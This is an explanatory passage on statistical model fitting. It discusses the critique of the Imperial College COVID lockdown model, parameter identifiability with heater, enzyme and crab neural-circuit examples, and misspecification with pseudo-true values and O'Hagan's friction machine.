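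The title is easier to defend than the claim of exaggeration. The mobility model also makes structural assumptions, and a low reproduction number on the day of lockdown doesn't show that it would have stayed low without a lockdown. In the third model, the interval for lockdown up to 5 May ran from −0.23 to 4.25, or from slightly harmful to enormously effective, which is hardly evidence of no effect. The mobility model's better score doesn't necessarily support using mobility, because that model also has a weekly noise term, absent from the *Nature* model, that lets transmission drift.

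### The Imperial team's reply

The Imperial team refereed the first draft by its critics, Chin and colleagues. In its review, the team proposed a model with mobility and a single measure, lockdown, and reported that lockdown still reduced transmission. Chin and colleagues objected to singling out one measure, so they included every measure in their third model. They also warned against drawing conclusions from that model, because measures affect mobility in ways that the equation doesn't represent.

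Gelman's *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) includes comments by two of the Imperial authors on a different study, which had found no clear benefit from mandatory closures. Flaxman argued that there had by then been so many second and third lockdowns that anyone could see the effects with the naked eye, and gave Ireland as an example. He also complained that people treat a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence of no effect. Samir Bhatt conceded that the difference between mandatory and voluntary measures was very important and still very hard to estimate, because it required knowing how far people complied.

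Later lockdowns are better evidence than another refit of the first wave, because they came at different times and in different circumstances. But they don't settle the original dispute over how much of the fall in March 2020 was due to government orders. Gelman points out that this question has no answer until somebody specifies the alternative to those orders. A lockdown may have much less effect on the virus if everyone is already at home than if nobody is.

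### What came from the data and what from the structure

The conclusion that transmission had fallen far enough for the epidemic to shrink came mostly from the data. Deaths rose steeply and then declined, and no plausible model could reproduce that without a large fall in the reproduction number. Flaxman and colleagues also cite independent estimates that agree with theirs. A French study based on hospital records estimated the reproduction number at 0.67, compared with their 0.68, and Germany's public health institute reported 0.76, compared with their 0.71.

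The inferred date and cause of the fall came largely from the model's structure. The reproduction number could change only on the day a measure began, so the fit had to attribute the whole decline to measures. Like the sunlight in the heated room, voluntary caution coincided with the recorded input, and the model attributed its effect to that input. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* supports this reading. It tested three kinds of method on US data and found that those without an explicit control group tended to overestimate the effects of measures, because people were voluntarily changing their behaviour at the same time.

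Later evidence also counts against the assumption that measures work equally well everywhere. *Evaluating the direct effect of vaccination and non-pharmaceutical interventions*, which covers almost three years and 38 European countries, found that stricter measures were associated with fewer cases, but that their effectiveness varied substantially between countries.

The 3.1 million averted deaths depend even more on the model's structure. Flaxman and colleagues got this figure by keeping the reproduction number at its starting value until 4 May and comparing the resulting deaths with those in the fitted model. The 11 countries had about 129,000 deaths and an estimated 12 to 15 million infections, so a little under 1% of infected people died. At roughly that rate, another 3.1 million deaths would require well over 300 million infections in a population of 375 million. The estimate is therefore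 close to the result of assuming that nearly everybody catches the virus, and it hardly depends on how well lockdown worked. Flaxman and colleagues call the scenario "illustrative only" and acknowledge that people would have changed their behaviour even without government measures, which would have lowered the death toll, and that overwhelmed hospitals would have raised it.

### Smuggled in or written down

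Critics of grey-box modelling can take this case as proof that investigators hide their conclusions in the model class. The Imperial team had tried to be neutral. In the earlier version of the model, they gave each measure a 48% prior probability of not reducing transmission at all, so that the result would depend on the data. They also chose a simple step function for R(t) in order "to minimize the impact of strong prior assumptions". But the step function was itself a very strong assumption, because it gave zero probability to any fall in transmission between measures, and no neutral prior on the α's could correct for that.

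In their defence, Flaxman and colleagues state the assumption in their abstract, where they say they treat changes in transmission as an immediate response to measures "rather than gradual changes in behavior". The equations and code were public, so critics could find the disputed terms, change them and refit the model within months. They could not have done this with an expert's unexplained judgement that lockdowns work.

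Written assumptions also allow more systematic tests. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, numbered the assumptions behind their own earlier model and built eight models that differed in structure, including a version of the Imperial one. They say that the assumptions are false and test how much the results depend on each one. Models with noise in transmission, which can account for some unrecorded influences, gave steadier estimates than models without it and better predicted data from countries they had not been fitted to. Across the models with this noise, closing schools and universities together consistently had a large effect, and stay-at-home orders added a modest effect to that of the other measures. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence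 of COVID-19* took the same approach to the second wave, varying the structure, priors and data across 86 conditions.

The defence is convincing for specialists but weaker for everyone else, because the 81% and the 3.1 million reached newspapers and a courtroom without the sentence about gradual changes in behaviour. The interval of 75% to 87% made this worse, because it looks like a full statement of the uncertainty but covers only uncertainty about the parameters within one structure.

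Publishing several model structures together would help. In *Reply to Discussion by authors of Mishra et al*, a response to comments on a later Imperial model, Mishra argues that conflicting estimates from different models may even be an advantage, provided that people understand how the models differ. The later Imperial model let the reproduction number vary from week to week and had no terms for government measures. Chin and colleagues' most serious complaint is that the Imperial team already had the mobility data and the mobility model before the *Nature* paper came out, but reported only the model with the step function.

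## When the data single out one model within the class

Data can single out one model in a class only if no other model in the class makes the same predictions about everything the investigator records. If two models do, no amount of data can favour either, even if one of them is true. Bellman and Åström introduced the concept of structural identifiability to address this problem (*On Structural Identifiability*, 1970). They asked how much input-output measurements can reveal about a system's internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely.

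A parameter is *structurally identifiable* if perfect, unlimited data would leave only one possible value. It is *practically identifiable* if the finite, noisy data at hand confine it to a usefully narrow range. Practical identifiability requires structural identifiability, but many structurally identifiable parameters cannot be estimated precisely from the available data.

### A heater of unknown efficiency

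Suppose the heated room has a gas heater, and part of the heat escapes up the flue. The investigator records the power of the burning gas, P, but only a fraction e of it reaches the room:

C · dT/dt = (Ta − T)/R + e·P

Multiplying both sides by R gives

RC · dT/dt = (Ta − T) + eR·P

The three parameters now appear only in the products RC and eR. Multiplying e and C by any number k and dividing R by k changes neither product, so every predicted temperature stays the same.

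| e | R (K/kW) | C (kWh/K) | Warming from 2 kW of gas | Time constant | Electric power to stay 20 K warmer than outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 2 | 10 K | 10 hours | 4 kW |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | 1.6 | 10 K | 10 hours | 3.2 kW |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 K | 10 hours | 2 kW |

All three rows fit the record equally well, no matter how long it is or how accurate the thermometer is. Any of them can predict the temperature under gas heating, but they differ in how well the walls insulate, and therefore in how large an electric heater would have to be to replace the gas one. From physics, the investigator can add only that e cannot exceed 1, so R is at least 5.

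If the investigator assumes that e = 1, the fit gives a unique answer, R = 5, and with a long record the margin of error may be tiny. A colleague who assumes that e = 0.8 will get R = 6.25 from the same record, with an equally small relative margin of error. Neither assumption adds any evidence about the walls. The unrecorded sunlight in the earlier example had the same effect as a wrong efficiency. It added a quarter to the heating, so e was in effect 1.25 when the investigator had assumed it was 1.

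A different experiment can separate the parameters. An electric heater turns all its power into heat, so the investigator can put a 1 kW one in the room and measure how much warmer the room gets. The extra warming in kelvins equals R, and e and C then follow from the products. Similar trade-offs arise between physical parameters and correction terms, and between an agent's preferences and its biases.

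### Checking a model before collecting data

The products eR and RC are easy to spot in one equation, but not in a model with thirty parameters. An investigator can check a larger model by calculating how much each prediction changes when each parameter changes slightly, then seeing whether some of these effects cancel. In the room, raising e by 1%, lowering R by 1% and raising C by 1% together leaves every predicted temperature unchanged, to a first approximation. Heinrich, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2025) tested StrucID, a program that works this way, on sixteen models and found no wrong results. They conclude in *On structural and practical identifiability* that checking structural identifiability is no longer a bottleneck in building models. The check needs no data, so an investigator can do it before paying for an experiment.

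Sometimes perfect data leave a few separate values of a parameter possible. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) calls a parameter *globally* identifiable if only one value fits and *locally* identifiable if a finite number do. For example, a swallowed drug might pass from the gut into the blood at a rate of 1 per hour, leave the blood at 0.25 per hour, and spread through 20 litres of fluid. If the two rates were swapped and the volume were 5 litres, the concentration in the blood would follow exactly the same curve. Blood samples taken after a pill cannot distinguish these cases, but samples taken after an injection can, because an injected drug skips the gut.

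Alsammani also stresses that whether a parameter is identifiable depends on the model, the set of measurements and the assumption about the starting state. So calling a parameter identifiable makes little sense without saying what the investigator records.

### Changing the internal coordinates

A linear black-box model with hidden variables is never unique. In its usual form, it is

x(t+1) = F·x(t) + G·u(t)

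y(t) = H·x(t)

where x is a list of hidden variables, u is the inputs, y is the outputs, and F, G and H are matrices of coefficients. Now define new hidden variables z = M·x, where M is any invertible matrix. These obey equations of the same form, with F replaced by MFM⁻¹, G by MG and H by HM⁻¹, and the outputs are exactly the same. For a room with an air temperature and a wall temperature, for instance, someone could track the air temperature and the difference between the two instead. With two hidden variables, M contains four freely chosen numbers, and with five it contains 25.

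For linear models in which the inputs can influence every hidden variable and every hidden variable affects the outputs, this is the only source of ambiguity. Travis and Haddock (1981), in *On Structural Identification*, use this fact to test identifiability. The parameters of such a system are identifiable if and only if no other parameter values give a system that is equivalent in this sense.

An investigator can remove the freedom by giving the hidden variables a physical meaning. Let W be the wall temperature, C₁ and C₂ the heat capacities of the air and the wall, R₁ the thermal resistance between the air and the wall, and R₂ the resistance between the wall and outdoors. With an efficient heater, the equations are

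C₁ · dT/dt = (W − T)/R₁ + P

C₂ · dW/dt = (T − W)/R₁ + (Ta − W)/R₂

The thermometer measures the air temperature, which fixes two of the four numbers in M. The heater warms the air and not the wall, which fixes a third. No heat flows between the air and the wall when they are equally warm, which fixes the last number, the scale of W. The only M left is the one that changes nothing, so the data determine all four parameters. Engineers who first fit a black-box model and then convert it to a physical one, as Ljung describes, have to find M along with the physical parameters.

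The single answer is reliable only if the assumed physical facts are true. Suppose the wall is heavy and a fifth of the heat goes straight into it. The equations above can still reproduce every air temperature perfectly, but only with a value of C₁ that is 25% too high.

### A hard search with a unique answer

Difficulty in finding the best fit is not evidence that the parameters are non-identifiable. Ljung's enzyme example, whose squared error has many local minima, is a case where they are identifiable:

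dy/dt = θ₁·y/(θ₂ + y) − y + u

Here θ₁ is the highest speed that the reaction can reach, and θ₂ is the value of y at which it runs at half that speed. With v for dy/dt, the rearrangement described earlier gives

v·y + y² − u·y = θ₁·y + θ₂·(u − v − y)

Take two moments when u = 0. At one of them y = 4 and v = −2, and at the other y = 2 and v = −0.5. Substituting these gives

8 = 4θ₁ − 2θ₂

3 = 2θ₁ − 1.5θ₂

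The only solution is θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 2. With noisy readings, linear regression estimates θ₁ and θ₂ from hundreds of such equations. The local minima came from how the problem was written, not from a lack of information in the data.

When searches end at different parameter values, comparing their errors gives a first hint of the cause. If the endpoints fit the data equally well, the parameters are probably non-identifiable. If some fit worse than others, those searches probably got stuck.

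### Profile likelihood

The same enzyme parameters can be practically non-identifiable. Suppose y never rises above 0.02 in the record. Then θ₂ + y is almost the same as θ₂, and the reaction's speed is close to (θ₁/θ₂)·y. The speed with θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 2 differs by less than 1% from the speed with θ₁ = 30 and θ₂ = 20. Perfect data would still distinguish the two cases, but realistic measurements would determine little more than the ratio θ₁/θ₂.

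*Profile likelihood* can detect both problems. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, use it as follows:

1. Fit all the parameters and note the lowest error, which is the sum of squared errors after dividing each by the variance of the noise.
2. Move one parameter a little way from its best value and hold it there.
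3. Refit all the others and note the new lowest error.
4. Repeat further out in both directions, and plot the error against the parameter.

The 95% confidence interval contains the values for which the error rises by less than 3.84. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (Liu, Maini and Baker, 2025) gives the same limit as a fall of 1.92 in the log-likelihood.

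If the plot rises above the limit on both sides of its lowest point, the data confine the parameter to a finite range. A completely flat plot means the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. In the room with the gas heater, for example, holding R at 6.25 and refitting gives e = 0.8 and C = 1.6, with no increase in error. The plot for θ₁ in the small-y record has a lowest point, but as θ₁ increases, θ₂ increases with it and the error levels off. If it levels off below the limit, the interval has no upper end, which is how Raue and colleagues define practical non-identifiability.

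The investigator has to refit e and C for each value of R. If they were kept fixed, the error would rise steeply as R moved, and R would look well determined even if it were not.

Raue and colleagues tried the method on a model of STAT, a protein that carries signals from a cell's surface to its nucleus. The plots for four parameters were flat. The laboratory had measured the protein in arbitrary units, so doubling the assumed starting amount and halving two scale factors and one reaction rate leaves every prediction unchanged. This is the same problem as with the heater. Measuring the starting amount in absolute units would solve it, but repeating the same measurement more precisely would not.

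Heinrich and colleagues still consider profile likelihood the most accurate method for practical identifiability, but it is often slow because it requires repeated refitting. A faster method measures only how sharply the error curves upwards around the best fit. Wang and Hao (2025), in *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models*, define practical identifiability by this curvature alone, as summarised in the *Fisher information matrix*. This definition seems too lenient. In the small-y record, the curvature for θ₁ is slight but not zero, so θ₁ would count as practically identifiable even though the data put no upper limit on it.

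There is also no natural cutoff at which a range becomes too wide. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) treat practical identifiability as a matter of degree and score it by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the range's upper end to its lower end. A score of 1 means the upper end is ten times the lower one.

The information matrix is more useful for finding which *combinations* of parameters the data constrain. Each eigenvector is a combination, and its eigenvalue measures how tightly the data constrain it. Many biological models respond strongly to changes in a few combinations, which researchers call *stiff*, and hardly at all to changes in the others, which they call *sloppy*. Such a model may still predict well, because the combinations that the data leave open may not matter for the prediction, although they do matter for learning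 the mechanism.

### The crab's stomach

Crabs and lobsters have a small cluster of nerve cells, the stomatogastric ganglion, that produces rhythmic stomach movements. In one of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order. Biologists know which neurons connect to which, so the main unknowns are the *conductances*, which measure how easily current flows through each type of channel in a neuron and across each synapse. This should make the ganglion a good case for grey-box inference.

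Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, modelled this circuit as three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, used five or six versions of each neuron, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. In about 4 million of them, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. To find the realistic ones, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as its period and the length of each burst, and kept the circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the average on every feature. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

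These circuits had little in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Only the synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron had to be weak, as it is in the real animal. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits that produce almost identical bursts, although every conductance shown differs at least threefold between them.

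The criteria were broad, accepting any period from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. Prinz and colleagues therefore picked three circuits and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207, and the strengths of most synapses still covered the whole range. But even this doesn't show that the conductances are structurally non-identifiable, because 15 summary numbers contain much less information than complete, noise-free voltage traces.

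Whether real animals vary this much is a separate question. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, critically examined the conclusion that they do in light of their own experiments and models. By contrast, Alonso and Marder (2019), in *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior*, cite measurements in which components of the same identified neuron varied two- to sixfold between animals. The answer matters less for identifiability than it may seem, because even if all lobsters had the same circuit, an investigator with only these 15 features couldn't tell which of the 452,516 it was.

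In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) went further and inferred 31 conductances at once, eight in each of the three neurons and seven in the synapses. They simulated the circuit with random conductances and trained a neural network to infer from the rhythm's features which conductances could have produced them. Given 18 features of a recording from a real crab, the network returned a probability distribution over all 31 values, and for many conductances the plausible range was again very wide.

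But the values could not vary independently. When Gonçalves and colleagues drew each conductance separately from its own plausible range, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm. With all but two conductances fixed, the remaining two had to be finely tuned to each other. The team also found a path between two very different circuits along which the rhythm hardly changed, but a step off the path in the wrong direction quickly destroyed the rhythm. Likewise, in the gas-heated room, R could be anything from 5 upwards, but each value of R allowed only one value of e.

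Some of these relations also show up in living cells. When experimenters increased one potassium current in two of the crab's neurons, another current rose to compensate, and the corresponding conductances rise together in the inferred circuits. So the recording gave information about the mechanism, though mostly about how the conductances depend on each other rather than their individual values.

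### What a new experiment can separate

Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions often behave differently when disturbed. Alonso and Marder built six model neurons with similar bursts and up to threefold differences in conductance, then gradually removed one current at a time. The neurons responded very differently from one another. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, made 100 versions of the pyloric circuit with similar rhythms, then changed their 34 conductances by random amounts of up to 100%. Some versions kept the rhythm much better than others, but all 100 tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels.

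Conductances are easy to change directly in a simulation but harder to change in an animal, where changing the neuron's surroundings is more practical. Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, simulated this by varying the potassium concentration around a single neuron. With potassium at 4.5 millimoles per litre, two sets of conductances gave similar responses to a pulse of current, but at 12.5 the neurons burst spontaneously in different patterns. Other pairs went through the same sequence of patterns but at different potassium levels, so an experimenter who tested only one level could easily miss the difference.

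These results all come from models, but they suggest how to narrow down the crab's circuit. An investigator could record the real rhythm under several conditions and keep only the candidates that match it in all of them. Prinz and colleagues had already suggested that testing their circuits under different neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the rhythm, might reduce the number of candidates.

Liu and colleagues choose such disturbances deliberately. They take parameter sets that fit the existing data equally well and look for the input that would make their predictions differ most. One of their examples is a population of N cells that divide at rate r and die at rate δ, where K sets how strongly crowding slows division:

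dN/dt = r·N·(1 − N/K) − δ·N

An ordinary growth curve determines only r − δ and K(1 − δ/r), which is the density at which growth stops. All three rows of the following table therefore give the same curve. But if the experimenter takes away some nutrients and lowers K by 1,000, the final densities separate:

| r (per hour) | δ (per hour) | K (cells/mm²) | Final density | Final density with K lowered by 1,000 |
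|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 1,600 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 3,900 | 2,600 | 1,933 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 5,200 | 2,600 | 2,100 |

Liu and colleagues assume measurement noise of about 20 cells/mm², so these differences would be obvious. The experiment works only if the experimenter knows how much K has fallen. If that is unknown too, a small effect of the nutrients on K can make up for a low death rate, and the ambiguity returns.

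More data of the same kind can help when the problem is practical. In simulated outbreaks, Karami and colleagues generally got narrower intervals from longer records. For some parameters, they gained more by measuring extra quantities. Adding counts of infectious and recovered people to the count of new cases substantially improved the estimates of how quickly people become infectious and how quickly they recover.

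When the problem is structural, a longer record of the same quantities does not solve it. Alsammani lists the remedies as additional measurements, known starting conditions, fixed parameters and rewriting the model in terms of the combinations that the data can determine. Fixing a parameter helps only if its value comes from separate evidence, such as a laboratory test of the gas heater. Without such evidence, rewriting the model is more honest, though it means giving up on the individual values. An investigator who records only gas and temperature can report that eR is 5, but cannot determine under any heating schedule how much of that is due to the heater and how much to the walls.

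## What a fitted parameter means when the whole class is wrong

*Misspecification* means that no member of the class is true of the system. The data can still single out one member, but that member will be false. The model of the heated room was misspecified because its equation had no term for the unrecorded sunlight.

When a model class is misspecified, a fitted parameter usually still approaches a limit as data accumulate. This limit is the parameter's *pseudo-true value*. The pseudo-true thermal resistance was 6.25 K/kW for the sunlit room and about 4.5 K/kW for the room whose insulation got wet halfway through the record.

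### The closest member of the class

The pseudo-true value belongs to the member of the class that is closest to the truth, where the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures closeness. If p(y) is the true probability of an outcome y, and q(y) is the probability that a model gives it, the divergence is

D = Σ p(y) · ln[p(y)/q(y)]

The divergence is zero if the model gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. Take a fair coin and a model that puts the probability of heads at 0.6. Half the tosses are heads and contribute ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and half are tails and contribute ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223, so the average is 0.020. For a model that puts the probability of heads at 0.9, the divergence is 0.51. The divergence is large whenever a model gives a small probability to something that often happens.

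Maximum likelihood finds the member with the smallest divergence D, even when the truth is not in the class. The log-likelihood is the sum of ln q(y) over all the readings. With enough independent readings, the average per reading approaches Σ p(y) · ln q(y), which equals a constant minus D. The constant depends only on the truth, so the model with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest D.

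Robert Berk proved in 1966 that Bayesian belief concentrates on the closest members in the same way, and Halbert White proved the result for maximum-likelihood estimates in 1982. Both results hold under fairly mild conditions. If the model's errors are Gaussian with a fixed variance, D is proportional to the average squared gap between the true curve and the model's curve, so least squares also converges to the pseudo-true value.

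Control engineers reached a similar result once they stopped assuming that the model class contains the true system. According to Gevers, in *A Personal View on the Development of System Identification*, Ljung found that under reasonable conditions the estimate still converges to the value with the smallest expected prediction error. Gevers adds that parameter error is then meaningless, because there are no true parameters. This is right for the generic coefficients of a black-box model, but a physical parameter can have a true value even if the equation containing it is false.

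### A machine with friction

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives a very simple example. An investigator puts an amount of effort x into a machine and measures the work y that comes out. The model is

y = βx

where β is the rate at which the machine turns effort into work. The real machine loses some of the effort to friction, and loses a larger share of it as the effort increases:

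y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)

The true value of β is 0.65, because that is the slope of the real curve at very small efforts, where the losses vanish. O'Hagan fitted the straight line to noisy readings spread evenly over three ranges of effort. The figures in brackets are standard deviations:

| Readings | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
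| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The last row contains the pseudo-true values. They are all too low because the work per unit of effort, y/x, is always below 0.65. It is 0.591 at an effort of 2, 0.542 at 4 and 0.5 at 6. For a line through the origin, least squares gives

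β̂ = Σxy/Σx² = Σx²·(y/x)/Σx²

which is an average of these ratios, with more weight on the larger efforts. Apart from noise, an average of numbers below 0.65 cannot be 0.65, however many of them there are.

More readings reduce the standard deviation but do not bring the estimate closer to the truth. The true value is 5 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 readings between 2 and 6, and 17 with 91 readings. O'Hagan comments that "with more data we become more sure of these wrong values". Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), who studied the same machine in more detail, call such estimates biased and over-confident.

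The error is smaller in the first column, because friction matters less at small efforts. The 95% interval from 11 readings runs from about 0.43 to 0.67 and contains the true value, 0.65. With 31 readings the estimate is almost exactly right, but only because noise pushed it upwards. With 91 readings the true value is just inside the interval, and with four times as many it would probably be well outside. So a small data set can be better here than a large one, at least in that it is less likely to give a narrow interval that excludes the true value.

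The standard deviation measures only the scatter around the pseudo-true value, not the bias. White also showed that the usual formula can give the wrong value for this scatter when the model is misspecified, and he derived a corrected formula. Using it here would give a better interval around 0.529 but would not help an investigator find 0.65.

The pseudo-true value also depends on the experiment. If three investigators each tested the same machine over one of the three ranges, they would report different constants, each with a small margin of error. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon, 2016) describes the same dependence in engineering, where the best linear fit to a fixed curve changes with the distribution of the inputs.

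### Heating and cooling

In O'Hagan's second example, an object placed in a hot but cooling medium warms up and then cools down. The two-parameter model for its temperature at time t is θ₁·t·e^(−θ₂t), and the real temperature is 10t/(1 + t²/10)^1.5. The parameter θ₁ is the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10.

| | Times 0.1 to 1 | Times 0.2 to 2 | Times 0.4 to 4 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
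| Initial heating rate, θ₁ | 10.57 (0.11) | 11.11 (0.13) | 12.77 (0.19) | 10 |
| Maximum temperature | 19.42 (1.55) | 14.75 (0.38) | 11.85 (0.08) | 12.17 |

Each column uses 91 readings. Covering a longer period greatly improves the estimate of the maximum temperature, which the object actually reaches at time 2.24. But it worsens the estimate of the heating rate, because matching the cooling makes the fit less accurate early on.

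The other parameter, θ₂, controls the cooling and is harder to interpret, because cooling is exponential in the model but not in reality. O'Hagan settles on a true value of 0.413 by matching the model to reality at the point where the falling temperature curve stops steepening. Matching the time of the maximum instead would have given 0.447. Gevers's remark that there are no true parameters therefore fits θ₂ fairly well, but not θ₁, which anyone could define and measure without the model.

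### A memory that the system does not have

A misspecified class can also lead an investigator to infer a feature that the system lacks completely. Ljung describes an example by Enqvist, in which the system is

y(t) = u(t) + 0.01·u(t)³

In the system y = u + 0.01u³, the output depends only on the present input, and at u = 1 the cubic term adds just 1%. Yet for a certain bounded input, the best linear model is far from y = u. It makes the output depend on past inputs too, and it hugely amplifies slow changes.

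An input with this effect is easy to construct. Let e(t) be independent random numbers, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the input be

u(t) = e(t) − 1.98·e(t−1) + 0.9801·e(t−2)

The best linear prediction of the output from the same random numbers is then

ŷ(t) = 1.0548·e(t) − 2.0654·e(t−1) + 1.0340·e(t−2)

The first and third coefficients in the second line are about 5.5% larger than those above them, but the middle one is only 4.3% larger, because of how the cubic term affects the largest component. If all three ratios were equal, the best linear model would just multiply the present input by that ratio. Because they differ, knowing e helps, and although the investigator never sees e, it can be worked out from a long enough record of past inputs. A linear model with memory can therefore fit slightly better than one without, and least squares will produce the model with memory.

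The mismatch becomes obvious only when the input is steady. If e stayed at 1, the input would be 1 − 1.98 + 0.9801 = 0.0001 and the predicted output would be 0.0234, which is 234 times as large. So the model predicts that with the input held at 1, the output will eventually climb to 234, while the real output is 1.01.

An investigator who trusted the linear class would conclude that something inside the system accumulates, as water does in a tank. Little in the record would reveal the mistake, because this input contains hardly any slow changes. The effect depends on the shape of the input's distribution. *Structure Discrimination in Block-Oriented Models Using Linear Approximations* (2018), which also cites Enqvist, notes that it can occur when the input is not Gaussian.

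### A fair coin with two false hypotheses

In all these examples the fit settles on one answer, but it may not if two members of the class are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the investigator considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence from the truth is 0.020 for both.

The investigator starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule. Heads is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. When heads lead by 10, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favour of the second hypothesis, which is false.

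After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that heads or tails leads by at least 10. After 10,000 tosses, the chance is about 93%, and a typical lead is around 100, which gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 for one hypothesis over the other. A long experiment therefore normally produces strong belief in one of them.

The belief does not last either. The lead is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often, so the favoured hypothesis keeps changing. On average, the odds return to even about 80 times in the first 10,000 tosses and about 250 times in the first 100,000. The returns get rarer as the experiment goes on, so an investigator may spend a very long time nearly certain of one false hypothesis before becoming nearly certain of the other.

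Bayes' rule is working properly here. The investigator caused the problem by giving a fair coin a prior probability of zero, which no number of tosses can raise.

Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA seem to have met a version of this. They had long noticed that Bayesian methods give some trees implausibly high probabilities. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, attribute this to misspecification. When the models being compared are wrong to nearly the same degree, the method tends to support one of them strongly and reject the others.

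### Realizability

The coin example violates *realizability*, the assumption that the prior gives nonzero probability to the process generating the observations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this assumption for agents, including AI systems, that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of the world, and the truth will not be among its hypotheses. An investigator studying a coin or a heater is in a better position, but one studying a brain or an economy probably is not.

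Even without realizability, a Bayesian's predictions are never much worse than those of the best hypothesis in the class. In the coin example, each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, so the investigator gives any full sequence of tosses at least half the probability that the better hypothesis gives it. But this guarantee is only relative to the hypotheses in the class, and if they all predict badly, the investigator may too.

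Demski and Garrabrant list further problems. Beliefs can oscillate forever, and probabilities may be badly calibrated, as when the investigator expects 60% heads and gets 50%. Estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. Estimates of hidden variables can also be bad, and attempts to identify causes may fail. The last two problems are the most serious for grey-box modelling, since the investigator usually wants to learn hidden quantities and causes.

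### Good enough for what?

Many modellers would reply that they never expected their model to be true, and that it need only serve its purpose. The statistician Jorma Rissanen held that models can only perform better or worse, not be right or wrong. Gevers argues that once engineers accept that a model will be wrong, they can choose the experiment, the model class and the criterion so that the errors occur where they do little harm. He reports that very simple models often give excellent control of a plant if they capture a few basic features of its behaviour.

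When every model in the class is wrong, the closest one by Kullback–Leibler divergence may be a poor one for the job, so the modeller may need to do more than run a standard fit. In an example from Massari and Newton's *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, a coin has a 0.7 probability of heads, but a gambler considers only 0.45 and 0.9. She wins a dollar for each correct guess. The divergence is 0.127 for 0.45 and 0.154 for 0.9, so in the long run she becomes convinced of 0.45 and bets on tails, winning 30% of the time. If she believed 0.9, which fits worse, she would bet on heads and win 70% of the time. Fudenberg and Lanzani show in *Which misspecifications persist?* that a false model can survive in a population for this kind of reason, because those who switch to a better-fitting model choose actions with lower payoffs.

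O'Hagan separates three purposes, which are prediction within the range of the data, extrapolation, and learning a physical constant. The friction machine shows how differently one fit can do on each. The table uses the line fitted with unlimited readings between 0.1 and 4, and compares it with a line that has the true β:

| Effort | Real work | Fitted line, β = 0.565 | True constant, β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
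| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 3.90 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | 13.00 |

*Within the range of the data*, the reply mostly succeeds. The fitted line is never off by more than 0.1 units of work, which may be all the user needs. It predicts better than the true constant at every effort above 1.4, so accurate predictions are no evidence that the parameter is right. The stated uncertainty is still wrong. For an effort of 1.5, the model with 91 readings estimates the average work as 0.857, with a standard deviation of 0.018, but the real figure is 0.907, almost 3 standard deviations away.

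*Extrapolation* is much riskier. At an effort of 6 the fitted line is 13% too high, and at 20 it is 74% too high. The real machine can never produce more than 13 units of work, but the line rises without limit. Checking the model thoroughly between efforts of 0.1 and 4 shows very little about whether it is adequate at 20. To judge that, an investigator would need to know something about friction that is in neither the data nor the model.

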